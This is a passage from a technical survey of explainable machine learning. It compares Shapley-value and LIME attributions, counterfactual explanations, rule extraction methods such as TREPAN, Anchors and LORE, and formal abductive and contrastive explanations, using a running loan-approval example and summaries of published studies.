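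Fernández-Loría and colleagues built three examples to show that this problem goes beyond the choice of baseline. Each example has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, which all equal 1 in the case being explained. Removing a feature sets it to 0. The decision is positive if the score is at least 1.

In their first example, the score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, which is 22 when all three features are present. C raises the score by 20 if it is added last, by 10 if it is added second and by nothing if it is added first, so its Shapley value is 10. A and B get 6 each. C has the largest value but cannot affect the decision, because the score is at least 1 without C if A or B is present, and C adds nothing if both are absent.

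An obvious remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0. C then correctly gets 0, and A and B get 0.5 each. But two quite different scoring rules produce exactly the same values:

| Score | Shapley values for the decision (A, B, C) | Smallest sets whose removal changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + 10AC + 10BC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A and B together |
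| AB | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone |
| A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone; C alone |

Under the last rule, adding C changes the decision from negative to positive when A and B are both present, and from positive to negative when only one of them is. These effects cancel in the average, so C's attribution is 0 even though removing it would change the actual decision.

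The refused applicant matches the first row if average values replace the real ones. The Shapley values for the refusal are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for credit history and 0 for debt, and approval requires replacing both income and credit history. The applicant could not tell from the values alone whether improving just one of them would be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not blame the attribution methods for this, since the methods were designed to explain scores.

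### Loans, adverts and donation letters

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. They trained a model on 70% of these loans to predict default from 12 features, then simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 23%. They calculated SHAP values for the decision itself and removed a feature by replacing its value with the feature's average.

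SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refused applicants examined, but their counterfactual explanations differed. One applicant had asked for $28,000, about $16,000 more than average, and would have been approved with an average loan amount. Any of five combinations of changes that included an average income would also have led to approval, such as an average income and an average credit history. Another applicant had 15 counterfactual explanations, and only the one about the loan amount matched the first applicant's.

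They then allowed only the second applicant's loan amount and income to change. Replacing either one was enough for approval, and SHAP gave each a value of 0.5. When they made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to replace both, but each SHAP value was still 0.5.

However, the counterfactuals depended heavily on the default values. The researchers also tried replacing the averages with values predicted from each applicant's other features, based on applicants the system would approve. By this standard, all four loan amounts were normal, and the incomes were about $30,000 to $85,000 too low. Income alone was then enough to explain each refusal. A lender that chooses the defaults can therefore strongly influence which reason the applicant hears. The study involved no real applicants, so it shows that the two kinds of explanation differ in content,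 not that people understand one better.

Another of their studies used the pages that 587,745 Facebook users had "liked". A simulated company sent adverts to the 1% of users most likely to be over 50, as predicted from their likes across 10,822 pages. One targeted user was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. The researchers ran SHAP five times, and only Paul McCartney's page was among the three most important every time. The top three became stable only with eight times as many samples. A counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found at least five pages, including McCartney's, where removing that single like would have stopped the advert. The user's predicted probability was 42%, just above the threshold of 41.1%. Many pages probably had similar small effects, which would explain both the unstable ranking and why there were so many one-page counterfactuals.

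In the third study, a charity decided whom to write to by multiplying the outputs of two models, one for the probability of a donation and one for its size, and comparing the result with a threshold. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the second model, yet it was part of all six counterfactual explanations for the letter. A counterfactual search treats the two models and the threshold as one system, so there are no separate sets of attributions to reconcile.

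### Testing the top-ranked features

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing a top-ranked feature would change the decision, as readers may assume. To measure a feature's necessity, they let a program change only that feature and recorded what share of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed the feature and let the program change all the others. The more that fixing a feature reduces the share found, the more sufficient the feature is.

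Suppose the bank's program has to find one counterfactual. Income and credit history each have a necessity of 1, because a large enough improvement in either would lead to approval, and debt has a necessity of 0. All three features have a sufficiency of 0. For example, with income fixed at £30,000, an applicant with no debt and ten years of credit history would score 60, which is enough for approval.

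The experiments used 200 test cases from each of three datasets, with up to eight counterfactuals requested per case from DiCE and from the method of Wachter and colleagues. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. The other 17 features together almost always produced all the counterfactuals requested. Sufficiency was close to zero in both this dataset and one about income.

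The Lending Club data gave a different result because one feature dominated, the grade that the company assigns to each loan. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature alone almost always produced a counterfactual when the program needed to find only one, but the top feature's sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE.

These tests are severe. The counterfactuals for each case had to differ from one another, so a grade with seven levels, which offers only six alternatives, could never supply eight. Comparing one feature with 17 others combined also favours the 17. The rankings still carried some information, since higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The results are evidence against assuming that changing the "most important" feature will change the decision, but that feature may still have had a large influence on the score.

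Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also studied a model that uses 222 features to predict whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. The importance scores from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. LIME's third-ranked feature, often a nurse's rating of how urgent the case was, produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. An auditor who used only LIME might have concluded that the model relied mainly on the patients' complaints. SHAP and the counterfactuals gave more reason to look at demographic features, such as race and gender. In all these tests, SHAP used a single reference case of median values, because a larger set would have been slow. The researchers accept that this may have put SHAP at a disadvantage.

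### Attributions built from counterfactuals

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues derive a feature attribution from a set of counterfactuals by scoring each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change it. Of the bank's four counterfactuals, one for each distance measure, three change income, two change debt and two change credit history. Income therefore scores 0.75, and debt and credit history score 0.5 each. Debt ties with credit history here, although it had the smallest SHAP value.

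Such a count records whether a feature changed but not how much that feature affects the decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that gives a positive decision when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. Both features range from 0 to 1, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained.

| Method | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, compared with the median case | 1.00 | 0.00 |
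| SHAP, compared with the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same share with the method of Wachter and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The counts are almost equal although x₁ has 4.5 times the weight, because lowering either feature is enough to change the decision. The SHAP values in the second row are fragile too. If the median of x₂ is 0.5, keeping x₁ at 1 brings the score to exactly 0.5, so SHAP attributes the whole decision to x₁. If the median were 0.49, the score would fall just below 0.5, and each feature would get a SHAP value of 0.5.

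In the German credit data, the counts of changes from DiCE had a weak (below 0.25) and sometimes negative correlation with the scores from LIME and SHAP. DiCE's diversity term probably accounts for part of this, because it evens out the counts. The method of Wachter and colleagues has no such term, and its counts agreed better with LIME and SHAP. A count of changes therefore depends partly on the settings of the program that produced the counterfactuals.

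A counterfactual can also replace the average applicant as the baseline. If the baseline is the same applicant with an income of £43,000, the contributions are −13 for income and 0 for the other features. If it is the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, they are about −8.6 for income, −1.4 for debt and −3.1 for credit history. Both sets add up to the applicant's 13-point shortfall, so they explain the refusal rather than the distance from the average. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values with a counterfactual baseline inherently contrastive, and warns that other versions can be sensitive to an arbitrary baseline.

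*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical account of how the two kinds of explanation are related. Shapley values are calculated from a function v(S), which for a yes-or-no decision is the probability that the outcome occurs when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. This probability measures how sufficient S is for the outcome, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to S increases sufficiency. A counterfactual describes whether changing the feature would undo the decision, which a Shapley value does not directly measure.

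If the average applicant earned only £30,000, the score would be 40, so the low income is sufficient for refusal. But giving the refused applicant an average income brings the score to only 42, so the low income is not necessary for refusal. (The test by Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues counts income as necessary because it allows income to change to any value, not just the average.) Income and credit history together are both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes searching for small sets of features that have both properties, because a set chosen for only one of them can leave out important features. Watson and colleagues list the smallest sets that reach a chosen level of sufficiency, which preserves the combinations that a Shapley value loses by averaging.

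### Why attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods commonly disagree with each other, as LIME and SHAP do. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and called this the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that no attribution method can satisfy every requirement in a certain small, reasonable set.

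Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. If the bank used a debt-free applicant with an average income and credit history as the baseline, who would score 58, the contributions would be −10 for income, −10 for debt and −6 for credit history. Debt would move from last place to joint first without any change to the model or the applicant.

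Another choice is how to fill in the missing features. Suppose the applicant's file contains a postcode that the formula does not use. If the program draws the missing values independently of the known ones, the postcode gets a contribution of zero. If it draws values typical of people with that postcode, knowing the postcode changes the expected income, and the postcode gets a nonzero contribution. The first method suits someone who wants to know which features the model uses, and the second suits someone who wants to know which features predict its output. The two methods agree in general only when the features are statistically independent.

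Sarpong and Commey therefore think it usually makes little sense to ask which attribution is correct until someone has specified the requirements. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report their assumptions along with their results. The checklist would help a researcher who can compare baselines, but a loan applicant who receives a single ranking cannot tell how another baseline would have changed it.

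The format of the data can also affect feature attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping a numerical feature into bands while keeping the model the same. The grouping changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but in one setting 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values and no change of class. The changes mostly affected the size of the contributions rather than the order of the features. For LIME, using five or more bands made no more difference than running LIME again.

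### How reliable SHAP is

SHAP can also give different explanations of the same prediction when it is run again on the same model and data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used it to explain the same predictions five times, each time filling in missing features from a different sample of 100 cases. For one refused borrower, the top three features in the first run were the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while in another run they were savings, the current account and credit history.

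How often the top feature changes between runs depends on the data. With a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, and in 32.0% with a better sampling method. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. The attribution values often changed very little, but where several features have similar contributions, a small change is enough to reorder them. Explanations of confident predictions were generally more stable.

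Using a fixed summary of the data instead of a random sample made the runs agree more with each other, but their top features often differed from those found with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting the spread of the results. This can be slow, since explaining 9,000 cases a single time took about 24 hours on a graphics processor in one of their tests. For linear models and some others, an exact calculation avoids the sampling problem.

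Other criticisms apply to exact Shapley values as well. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), two features that become nearly identical should receive matching attributions, and exact Shapley values do not guarantee this. Suppose a bank records both annual and monthly income but its formula uses only the annual figure. SHAP may give all the credit to annual income, which accurately describes the formula but could mislead someone who wants to know whether income matters.

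Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make a stronger objection with very small models. One has two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The top row is the case to explain. When the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is, so only the first feature seems to matter. The average output of the four rows is 0.75. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average to 1, an increase of 0.25. But if the second feature is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it by 0.25. The two effects cancel, so the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0, while the second gets 0.25.

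The calculation is correct, so the dispute is about what importance means. The second feature affects the output when the first is 0, and SHAP includes those cases. Létoffé and colleagues consider them irrelevant to this prediction because changing the second feature alone would not change the prediction. Their reading is more natural for someone asking about a particular decision. But they chose the outputs so that the effects would cancel exactly, and the example does not show how often this happens in models people use.

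Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, had already reported that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) advises against using the standard definition at all, since it is unclear when the values will mislead. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a logical test, where v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise.

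Létoffé and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0 for images of handwritten digits and ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across ten tabular datasets. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods. This conclusion is too strong for the datasets with the highest averages, but the rankings did differ considerably on most of the others.

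### Where attribution is more useful

Developers often care more about a model's score than about any one decision, and an attribution can reveal a suspicious influence on the score even when the decision would have been the same without it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. A counterfactual search might have missed the problem in messages where removing "Posting" was not enough to change the classification.

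Attribution also suits scores that have no threshold. If an insurer uses a model to set a premium, a customer can ask how much each feature added to it. To produce a counterfactual, someone must first choose a target premium.

Critics also object that one decision can have many counterfactuals, while SHAP gives each feature a single number. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that an organisation can rank the counterfactuals and show only the most useful. In the Facebook study, for instance, they made the program prioritise well-known pages because the user would recognise them. SHAP's numbers are not unique either, since they depend on the baseline and often on the sample. Still, once the bank has chosen a baseline, an attribution covers every feature, whereas a single counterfactual leaves out the alternatives.

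Such an omission can matter when the data are wrong. Suppose another applicant has an income of £40,000, four years of credit history and debts of £3,000, for a score of 46, which should lead to approval. The bank's file wrongly records the debts as £13,000, so the score is 26 and the bank refuses the application. The closest counterfactual by Manhattan distance raises income to £59,000 and omits debt. The attribution is 0 for income, −6 for credit history and −18 for debt, so the applicant has good reason to check the debt figure.

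## Rule extraction compared with counterfactual explanation

A rule includes the conditions under which it holds. The rule for the refused applicant, for example, covers everybody with an income of £30,000 or less and a credit history of four years or less. A counterfactual describes only one changed case, and an attribution for one applicant does not show which other applicants it applies to. Some methods of rule extraction describe a whole model with rules, while others describe its behaviour near a single case.

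### Extracting rules from neural networks

Researchers first extracted rules from neural networks. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work to the late 1980s, when Gallant derived if-then rules from a simple network so that an expert system built on it could explain its conclusions. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the many methods that existed by the mid-1990s in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. They argued that networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain their outputs, and sorted the methods by how they treat the network's internal structure.

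Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the sum is high enough, much as the bank's formula leads to approval at 45. A program can therefore search for combinations of inputs that always switch the unit on. Pedagogical methods derive rules that connect the network's inputs directly to its outputs, without examining individual units, so they would now be called model-agnostic. Eclectic methods combine elements of both.

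The survey also gave four criteria for judging the extracted rules. Fidelity is how often the rules agree with the network, and accuracy is how often they classify new cases correctly. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify cases the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

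Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, objected that methods working unit by unit typically produced far too many rules for anyone to understand. Their pedagogical method, TREPAN, builds a small decision tree by putting questions to the network:

1. It runs the network on the training cases and uses the network's answers in place of the correct ones.
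2. It picks the point in the tree where another question could improve fidelity most. The priority of each point is the share of cases that reach it multiplied by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong.
3. It invents further cases that would reach this point, until it has at least 1,000, and runs the network on them.
4. It adds the question that best separates the network's different answers.
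5. It repeats the last three steps until the network gives nearly all cases at each endpoint the same answer, or the tree reaches a size limit.

A point that 40% of cases reach, with 10% of them wrong, has a priority of 0.04. A point that 10% of cases reach, with half of them wrong, has a priority of 0.05, so it gets the next question. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer training cases to work with as the tree grows deeper, whereas TREPAN can generate as many as it needs. However, it draws each feature's value separately, so it may ask the model about implausible combinations.

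A question in the tree can also be whether at least a certain number of conditions on a list are met. For a loan, the question might be whether the applicant meets at least two of these: an income of £40,000 or more, debts of £4,000 or less, and a credit history of six years or more.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets with a limit of 15 questions and compared it with C4.5, a program that learns trees directly from the data.

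| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of C4.5 | Accuracy of TREPAN | Fidelity of TREPAN | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

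TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, but each question could contain several conditions, and on three of the datasets TREPAN's trees had at least as many conditions in total as C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik counted conditions because comprehensibility is hard to measure, and they did not test whether people understood the trees.

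### Fidelity and size

The size limit keeps a tree readable but lowers its fidelity. The bank approves 3,055 of the 14,091 possible combinations of inputs, or 22%. If all combinations count equally, a tree with no questions that refuses everyone already has a fidelity of 78%. The best single question is whether income is at least £50,000, which raises fidelity to 83%. Further questions would raise it more, but an ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed value, so it can only approximate the bank's sloping boundary with a series of small steps.

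The one-question tree would mislead the refused applicant into aiming for an income of £50,000, when £43,000 would be enough for the bank's approval. Counterfactuals taken from a simplified model are especially prone to such errors because they lie close to the decision boundary, where it is most likely to disagree with the original model.

Fidelity can also conflict with accuracy. If a network wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, a rule that copies the refusal gains fidelity but loses accuracy. Researchers have often found that extracted rules predicted new cases better than the network did, in which case perfect fidelity would make the rules less accurate. Zhou concludes that someone who wants an accurate and readable model should ignore fidelity, whereas someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. A refused applicant needs fidelity because the bank acted on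 the network's output, even if that output was wrong.

### Anchors

A small tree that imitates a whole model can mislead people because they do not know where it matches the model. For this reason Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, turned to rules for single cases in *Anchors* (2018). They also saw a problem with LIME. If it gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect "not" to count as positive elsewhere, which would be wrong for "not good". An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other features are. For this sentence, the anchor is that both "not" and "bad" occur.

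An anchor's precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for a randomly altered case that satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the probability that a randomly altered case satisfies the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% and prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those that qualify.

The basic version of the program starts with an empty rule. At each step it tries every condition that is true of the case and adds the one that gives the rule the highest estimated precision. To save time, it concentrates its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The table shows these steps for the refused applicant, assuming all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

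| Conditions for refusal | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% |
| Debt of £5,000 or more | 85% | 76% |
| Credit history of four years or less | 89% | 45% |
| Income of £30,000 or less | 98% | 51% |
| Income of £30,000 or less and credit history of four years or less | 100% | 23% |

The program would stop at "Income of £30,000 or less", because the rule's 98% precision is enough. But that rule also fits someone with no debt and ten years of credit history, who gets the loan. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, criticises explanation methods without formal guarantees because the same explanation can fit both a refused application and an approved one. Raising the required precision to 99% would add the condition about credit history, but coverage would fall by more than half. The precision also depends on how the program draws the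 altered cases. If many real applicants had low incomes, long credit histories and no debt, the shorter rule would be wrong more often.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to a model of 400 trees trained on Lending Club loans. A credit score of 649 or less was alone enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one loan with a middling score, the anchor for predicting a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. They note that anchors may need more conditions for cases near the decision boundary. The anchors for another model, which predicts reoffending, included race and gender, so they called that model unfair for bail decisions.

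### LORE

An anchor for a refusal does not tell the applicant how to get approved. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti et al., 2018) proposed LORE, a method that returns a rule for the actual decision and counterfactual rules for a different decision.

LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate two groups of cases similar to the original. The model gives one group the same decision as the original and the other group a different decision. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the groups as balanced in size, so the program has examples from both sides of the model's decision boundary. LORE then trains a decision tree on both groups. The path that the original case follows through the tree becomes the rule for the actual decision, and paths that lead to a different decision with few changes to the case become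 the counterfactual rules.

For the refused applicant, the tree might first ask whether income is at least £43,000 and, if not, whether the credit history is at least nine years. It would produce these rules:

- **The actual decision:** with an income below £43,000 and a credit history of less than nine years, the bank refuses.
- **One counterfactual rule:** with an income of at least £43,000, the bank approves.
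- **Another counterfactual rule:** with a credit history of at least nine years, the bank approves.

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) presents the counterfactual rules as what LORE adds to Anchors. They cover a range of values, such as every income from £43,000 upwards, whereas an ordinary counterfactual gives a single figure. All three rules are correct for people with debts of about £5,000 whose other figures are close to the applicant's, but they can be wrong for people who differ more, because they come from the tree rather than the bank's model. An applicant with an income of £43,000, four years of credit history and debts of £20,000 scores only 15. A lender that uses LORE should therefore run the original model on the changed case before telling anyone what would have led to approval.

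### Turning attributions into rules

Searching for rules directly becomes slow when a case has thousands of values, as a long heart recording does. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) presents a method that starts instead from the importance scores that LIME or SHAP assigns to each moment of a recording. PHAR selects the most important moments and looks for ranges within which the values can vary without changing the model's prediction, so each range works like a semifactual. It produces rules such as "If the signal stays between 0.2 and 0.5 at these moments, the model predicts a normal heartbeat."

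PHAR can also merge rules from LIME, SHAP and Anchors into a single rule for each case. Mozolewski and colleagues measured the rules' coverage, their confidence (which corresponds to precision), the number of features per rule and the share of cases for which the method found any rule. On a standard archive of time series datasets, PHAR performed about as well as Anchors overall, covered more cases per rule and handled long recordings better. Merging gives the user one clear rule but hides any disagreement between the original methods.

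### AXps and CXps

Anchors and LORE use samples to estimate where a rule holds. If researchers can write the model as logical statements, an automated solver can prove where the rule holds. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to show that the reasons for a decision determine the ways of changing it, and vice versa.

Let v be the actual case, with the value vⱼ for feature j. There are two kinds of formal explanation:

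- An **AXp**, or abductive explanation, is a minimal set X of features such that *every* possible case with the values vⱼ for the features in X gets the same decision as v.
- A **CXp**, or contrastive explanation, is a minimal set Y of features such that *some* possible case gets a different decision although it differs from v only in features in Y.

"Minimal" means that the set no longer works if any feature is left out. A larger set can be minimal too, so one case may have several AXps of different sizes.

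Changing either income or years of credit history alone can get the refused applicant approved. Changing debt alone cannot, because the score would still be 42 with no debt. The CXps are therefore {income} and {years of credit history}. The only AXp is {income, years of credit history}, because the bank refuses whatever the debt when both values are fixed, but if only one is fixed, the other could rise enough for approval.

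The AXp contains a feature from each CXp, as every AXp does. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. They derived this from Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faults.

Fixing a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every CXp. If it includes none of the features in some CXp, those features are all free to change, and changing them can alter the decision. Conversely, if the fixed features do not guarantee the decision, some case with the same fixed values gets a different decision, and the features that differ in that case contain a CXp with no fixed features. The AXps are the minimal sets that guarantee the decision, so they are the minimal sets that include a feature from every CXp. A similar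 argument shows that the CXps are the minimal sets that include a feature from every AXp.

The table adds two more refused applicants.

| Income, debt and years of credit history | Score | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 5 and 4 | 32 | {income, years} | {income}; {years} |
| 42, 5 and 4 | 44 | {income, debt, years} | {income}; {debt}; {years} |
| 10, 15 and 1 | −17 | {income}; {debt, years} | {income, debt}; {income, years} |

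An applicant who scores 44 could get the loan by improving any one feature slightly, so a rule that guarantees the refusal must include all three values. For the applicant who scores −17, the low income alone guarantees the refusal, and changing any one feature would not be enough to get the loan. So in this model, counterfactuals are shortest near the boundary, where rules need the most conditions, and rules are shortest far from it.

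### What the formal method finds in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues computed every AXp and CXp for the cases in six datasets, including ones about income, lending and reoffending. The models were collections of shallow decision trees. On average, a case needed between a few dozen and several hundred solver calls. There were generally fewer AXps than CXps, but the AXps were larger, and many CXps contained just one feature. The researchers suggest that users may prefer CXps because short explanations are easier to interpret.

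They also trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image changed the prediction. The generated images often had grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to rely on this defect. Across 100 images, they compared the pixels in the smallest CXps with the same number of pixels that SHAP ranked highest, and 40% matched. If the two methods had chosen pixels independently, the overlap would have been about 8%.

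A single decision tree can instead have far more AXps than CXps. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found an image of a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 AXps. They also proved that a program can always list all the CXps efficiently for a tree with yes-or-no features. Each CXp comes from a branch that ends in the other decision, so there can be no more CXps than such branches. A person who receives one of the image's AXps learns a true reason for the decision, but another AXp may contain quite different pixels.

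Formal methods can also shorten the rules of models that people already consider readable. Audemard and colleagues use a small decision tree that recognises *Cattleya* orchids by four features. For a plant with all four, the tree tests each one, but fragrant flowers and a sympodial form (spreading by side shoots) are enough to guarantee the answer. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021), a rule with four conditions has an AXp with only two. A lender that copies the matching rule from its system may therefore give an applicant conditions that made no difference to the decision.

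These guarantees have limits. The definitions treat every combination of values as possible, including implausible ones. If the refused applicant were too young to have more than four years of credit history, the low income alone would guarantee the refusal, because the best possible score would be 42. The duality theorem also applies only to changes that lead to any other decision, not to a chosen one. If the bank could approve, refuse or refer an application to a member of staff, a CXp for a refusal might lead to a referral. The solver can search specifically for changes that lead to approval, but the theorem does not apply to them. Finally, a CXp lists the features to change but not their new values, so {income} does not give the applicant the target of £43,000.

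### Five types of counterfactual

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper ask what people could reasonably require of a counterfactual and whether one method can meet all the requirements. Their example is a program that chooses an outing for a friend.

| | Friend likes climbing | Friend likes reading | Friend likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
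| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

They state nine requirements, or axioms. Success requires at least one explanation for every case, and Non-triviality rules out empty explanations. Equivalence requires the same explanations for all cases with the same decision. Feasibility allows only values that the case has, and Novelty allows only values that it lacks. Coreness allows only values shared by every case with the same decision.

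The other axioms concern how reliably an explanation changes the decision. Sceptical validity requires the decision to change whenever all the values in the explanation change and the rest of the case stays the same, whatever the new values are. Strong validity requires that no case containing the values in the explanation gets the original decision. Weak validity requires only that putting these values into the present case changes its decision.

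Amgoud and Cooper proved that seven combinations of axioms are impossible to satisfy together. All seven include Success, combined with:

- **Non-triviality, Feasibility and Novelty.** No value can be both present in a case and absent from it.
- **Feasibility and Weak validity.** Putting a case's own values into it changes nothing.
- **Non-triviality and Coreness.** The cases that lead to the cinema have no value in common.
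- **Non-triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility.** The program chooses the cinema both for a freezing day with a climber and for a mild day with a reader, so no explanation can consist of values found in both cases.
- **Feasibility and Sceptical validity.** On a freezing day with a reader, no part of the case is such that every replacement would avoid the cinema.
- **Novelty and Strong validity.** Suppose a lender approves applicants with no warning signs, reviews those with one of two possible signs and refuses those with both. For an applicant with only the first sign, neither removing it nor adding the second guarantees that there will be no review, and doing both leads to one.
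- **Non-triviality, Equivalence and Novelty.** Between them, the two kinds of reviewed applicant have every possible value, so no value is new to both.

A method that never returned an explanation would satisfy every axiom except Success, because the other axioms can only be violated by an explanation. The theorems therefore show which axioms a method must give up to return an explanation for every question.

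The possible combinations give five types of counterfactual, which Amgoud and Cooper call necessary or sufficient reasons. In their terms, a necessary reason is necessary for the decision that the model made, while a sufficient reason is sufficient *against* it. Audemard and colleagues use "sufficient reason" differently, to mean an AXp, because an AXp is sufficient *for* the decision.

| Type | Definition | Example |
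|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every case with this decision has these values | Hot weather is necessary for the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Changing these values to any others changes this case's decision | On a mild day with a climber, mild weather is necessary for the mountain |
| Global sufficient reason | No case with these values gets this decision | A liking for reading is sufficient against the mountain |
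| Sceptical sufficient reason | No case with these values gets this decision, and the present case has none of them | On a freezing day with a reader, hot weather is sufficient against the cinema |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into the present case changes its decision | On a freezing day with a reader, a liking for skiing is sufficient against the cinema, provided the day stays freezing |

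The global types are counterfactuals about a decision in general rather than one person's case. Amgoud and Cooper found only one earlier study of such explanations. They proved that methods that minimize the number of changed features or the distance, including DiCE and those of Wachter and colleagues, all produce credulous sufficient reasons. Nearly all existing methods produce this type.

In the loan example, the applicant's counterfactual income of £43,000 is a credulous reason, because it depends on the debt and credit history staying the same. A sceptical reason would be "With an income of £45,000 and no debt, you would have got the loan whatever your credit history." This sets a stricter condition, but it still holds if the bank has recorded the credit history wrongly.

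Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on earlier research showing that people prefer concise explanations, not on an experiment of their own. Necessary reasons are likely to be rare where features have many values. None exists for the refused applicant, since a change in income could also be a fall to £29,000. Amgoud and Cooper are also too harsh in calling explanations like CXps useless to people because these do not specify which new values would work. An applicant can still learn from a CXp which features to ask about, and the full set of CXps determines every AXp.

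### What each form costs

A rule remains true when details outside its conditions change. If the refused applicant's debts grow to £8,000, the rule about income and credit history still holds, but the counterfactual no longer works as advice, because an income of £43,000 would then give a score of only 39. The counterfactual has a narrow scope, but it is short and, unlike the rule, gives a figure to aim for.

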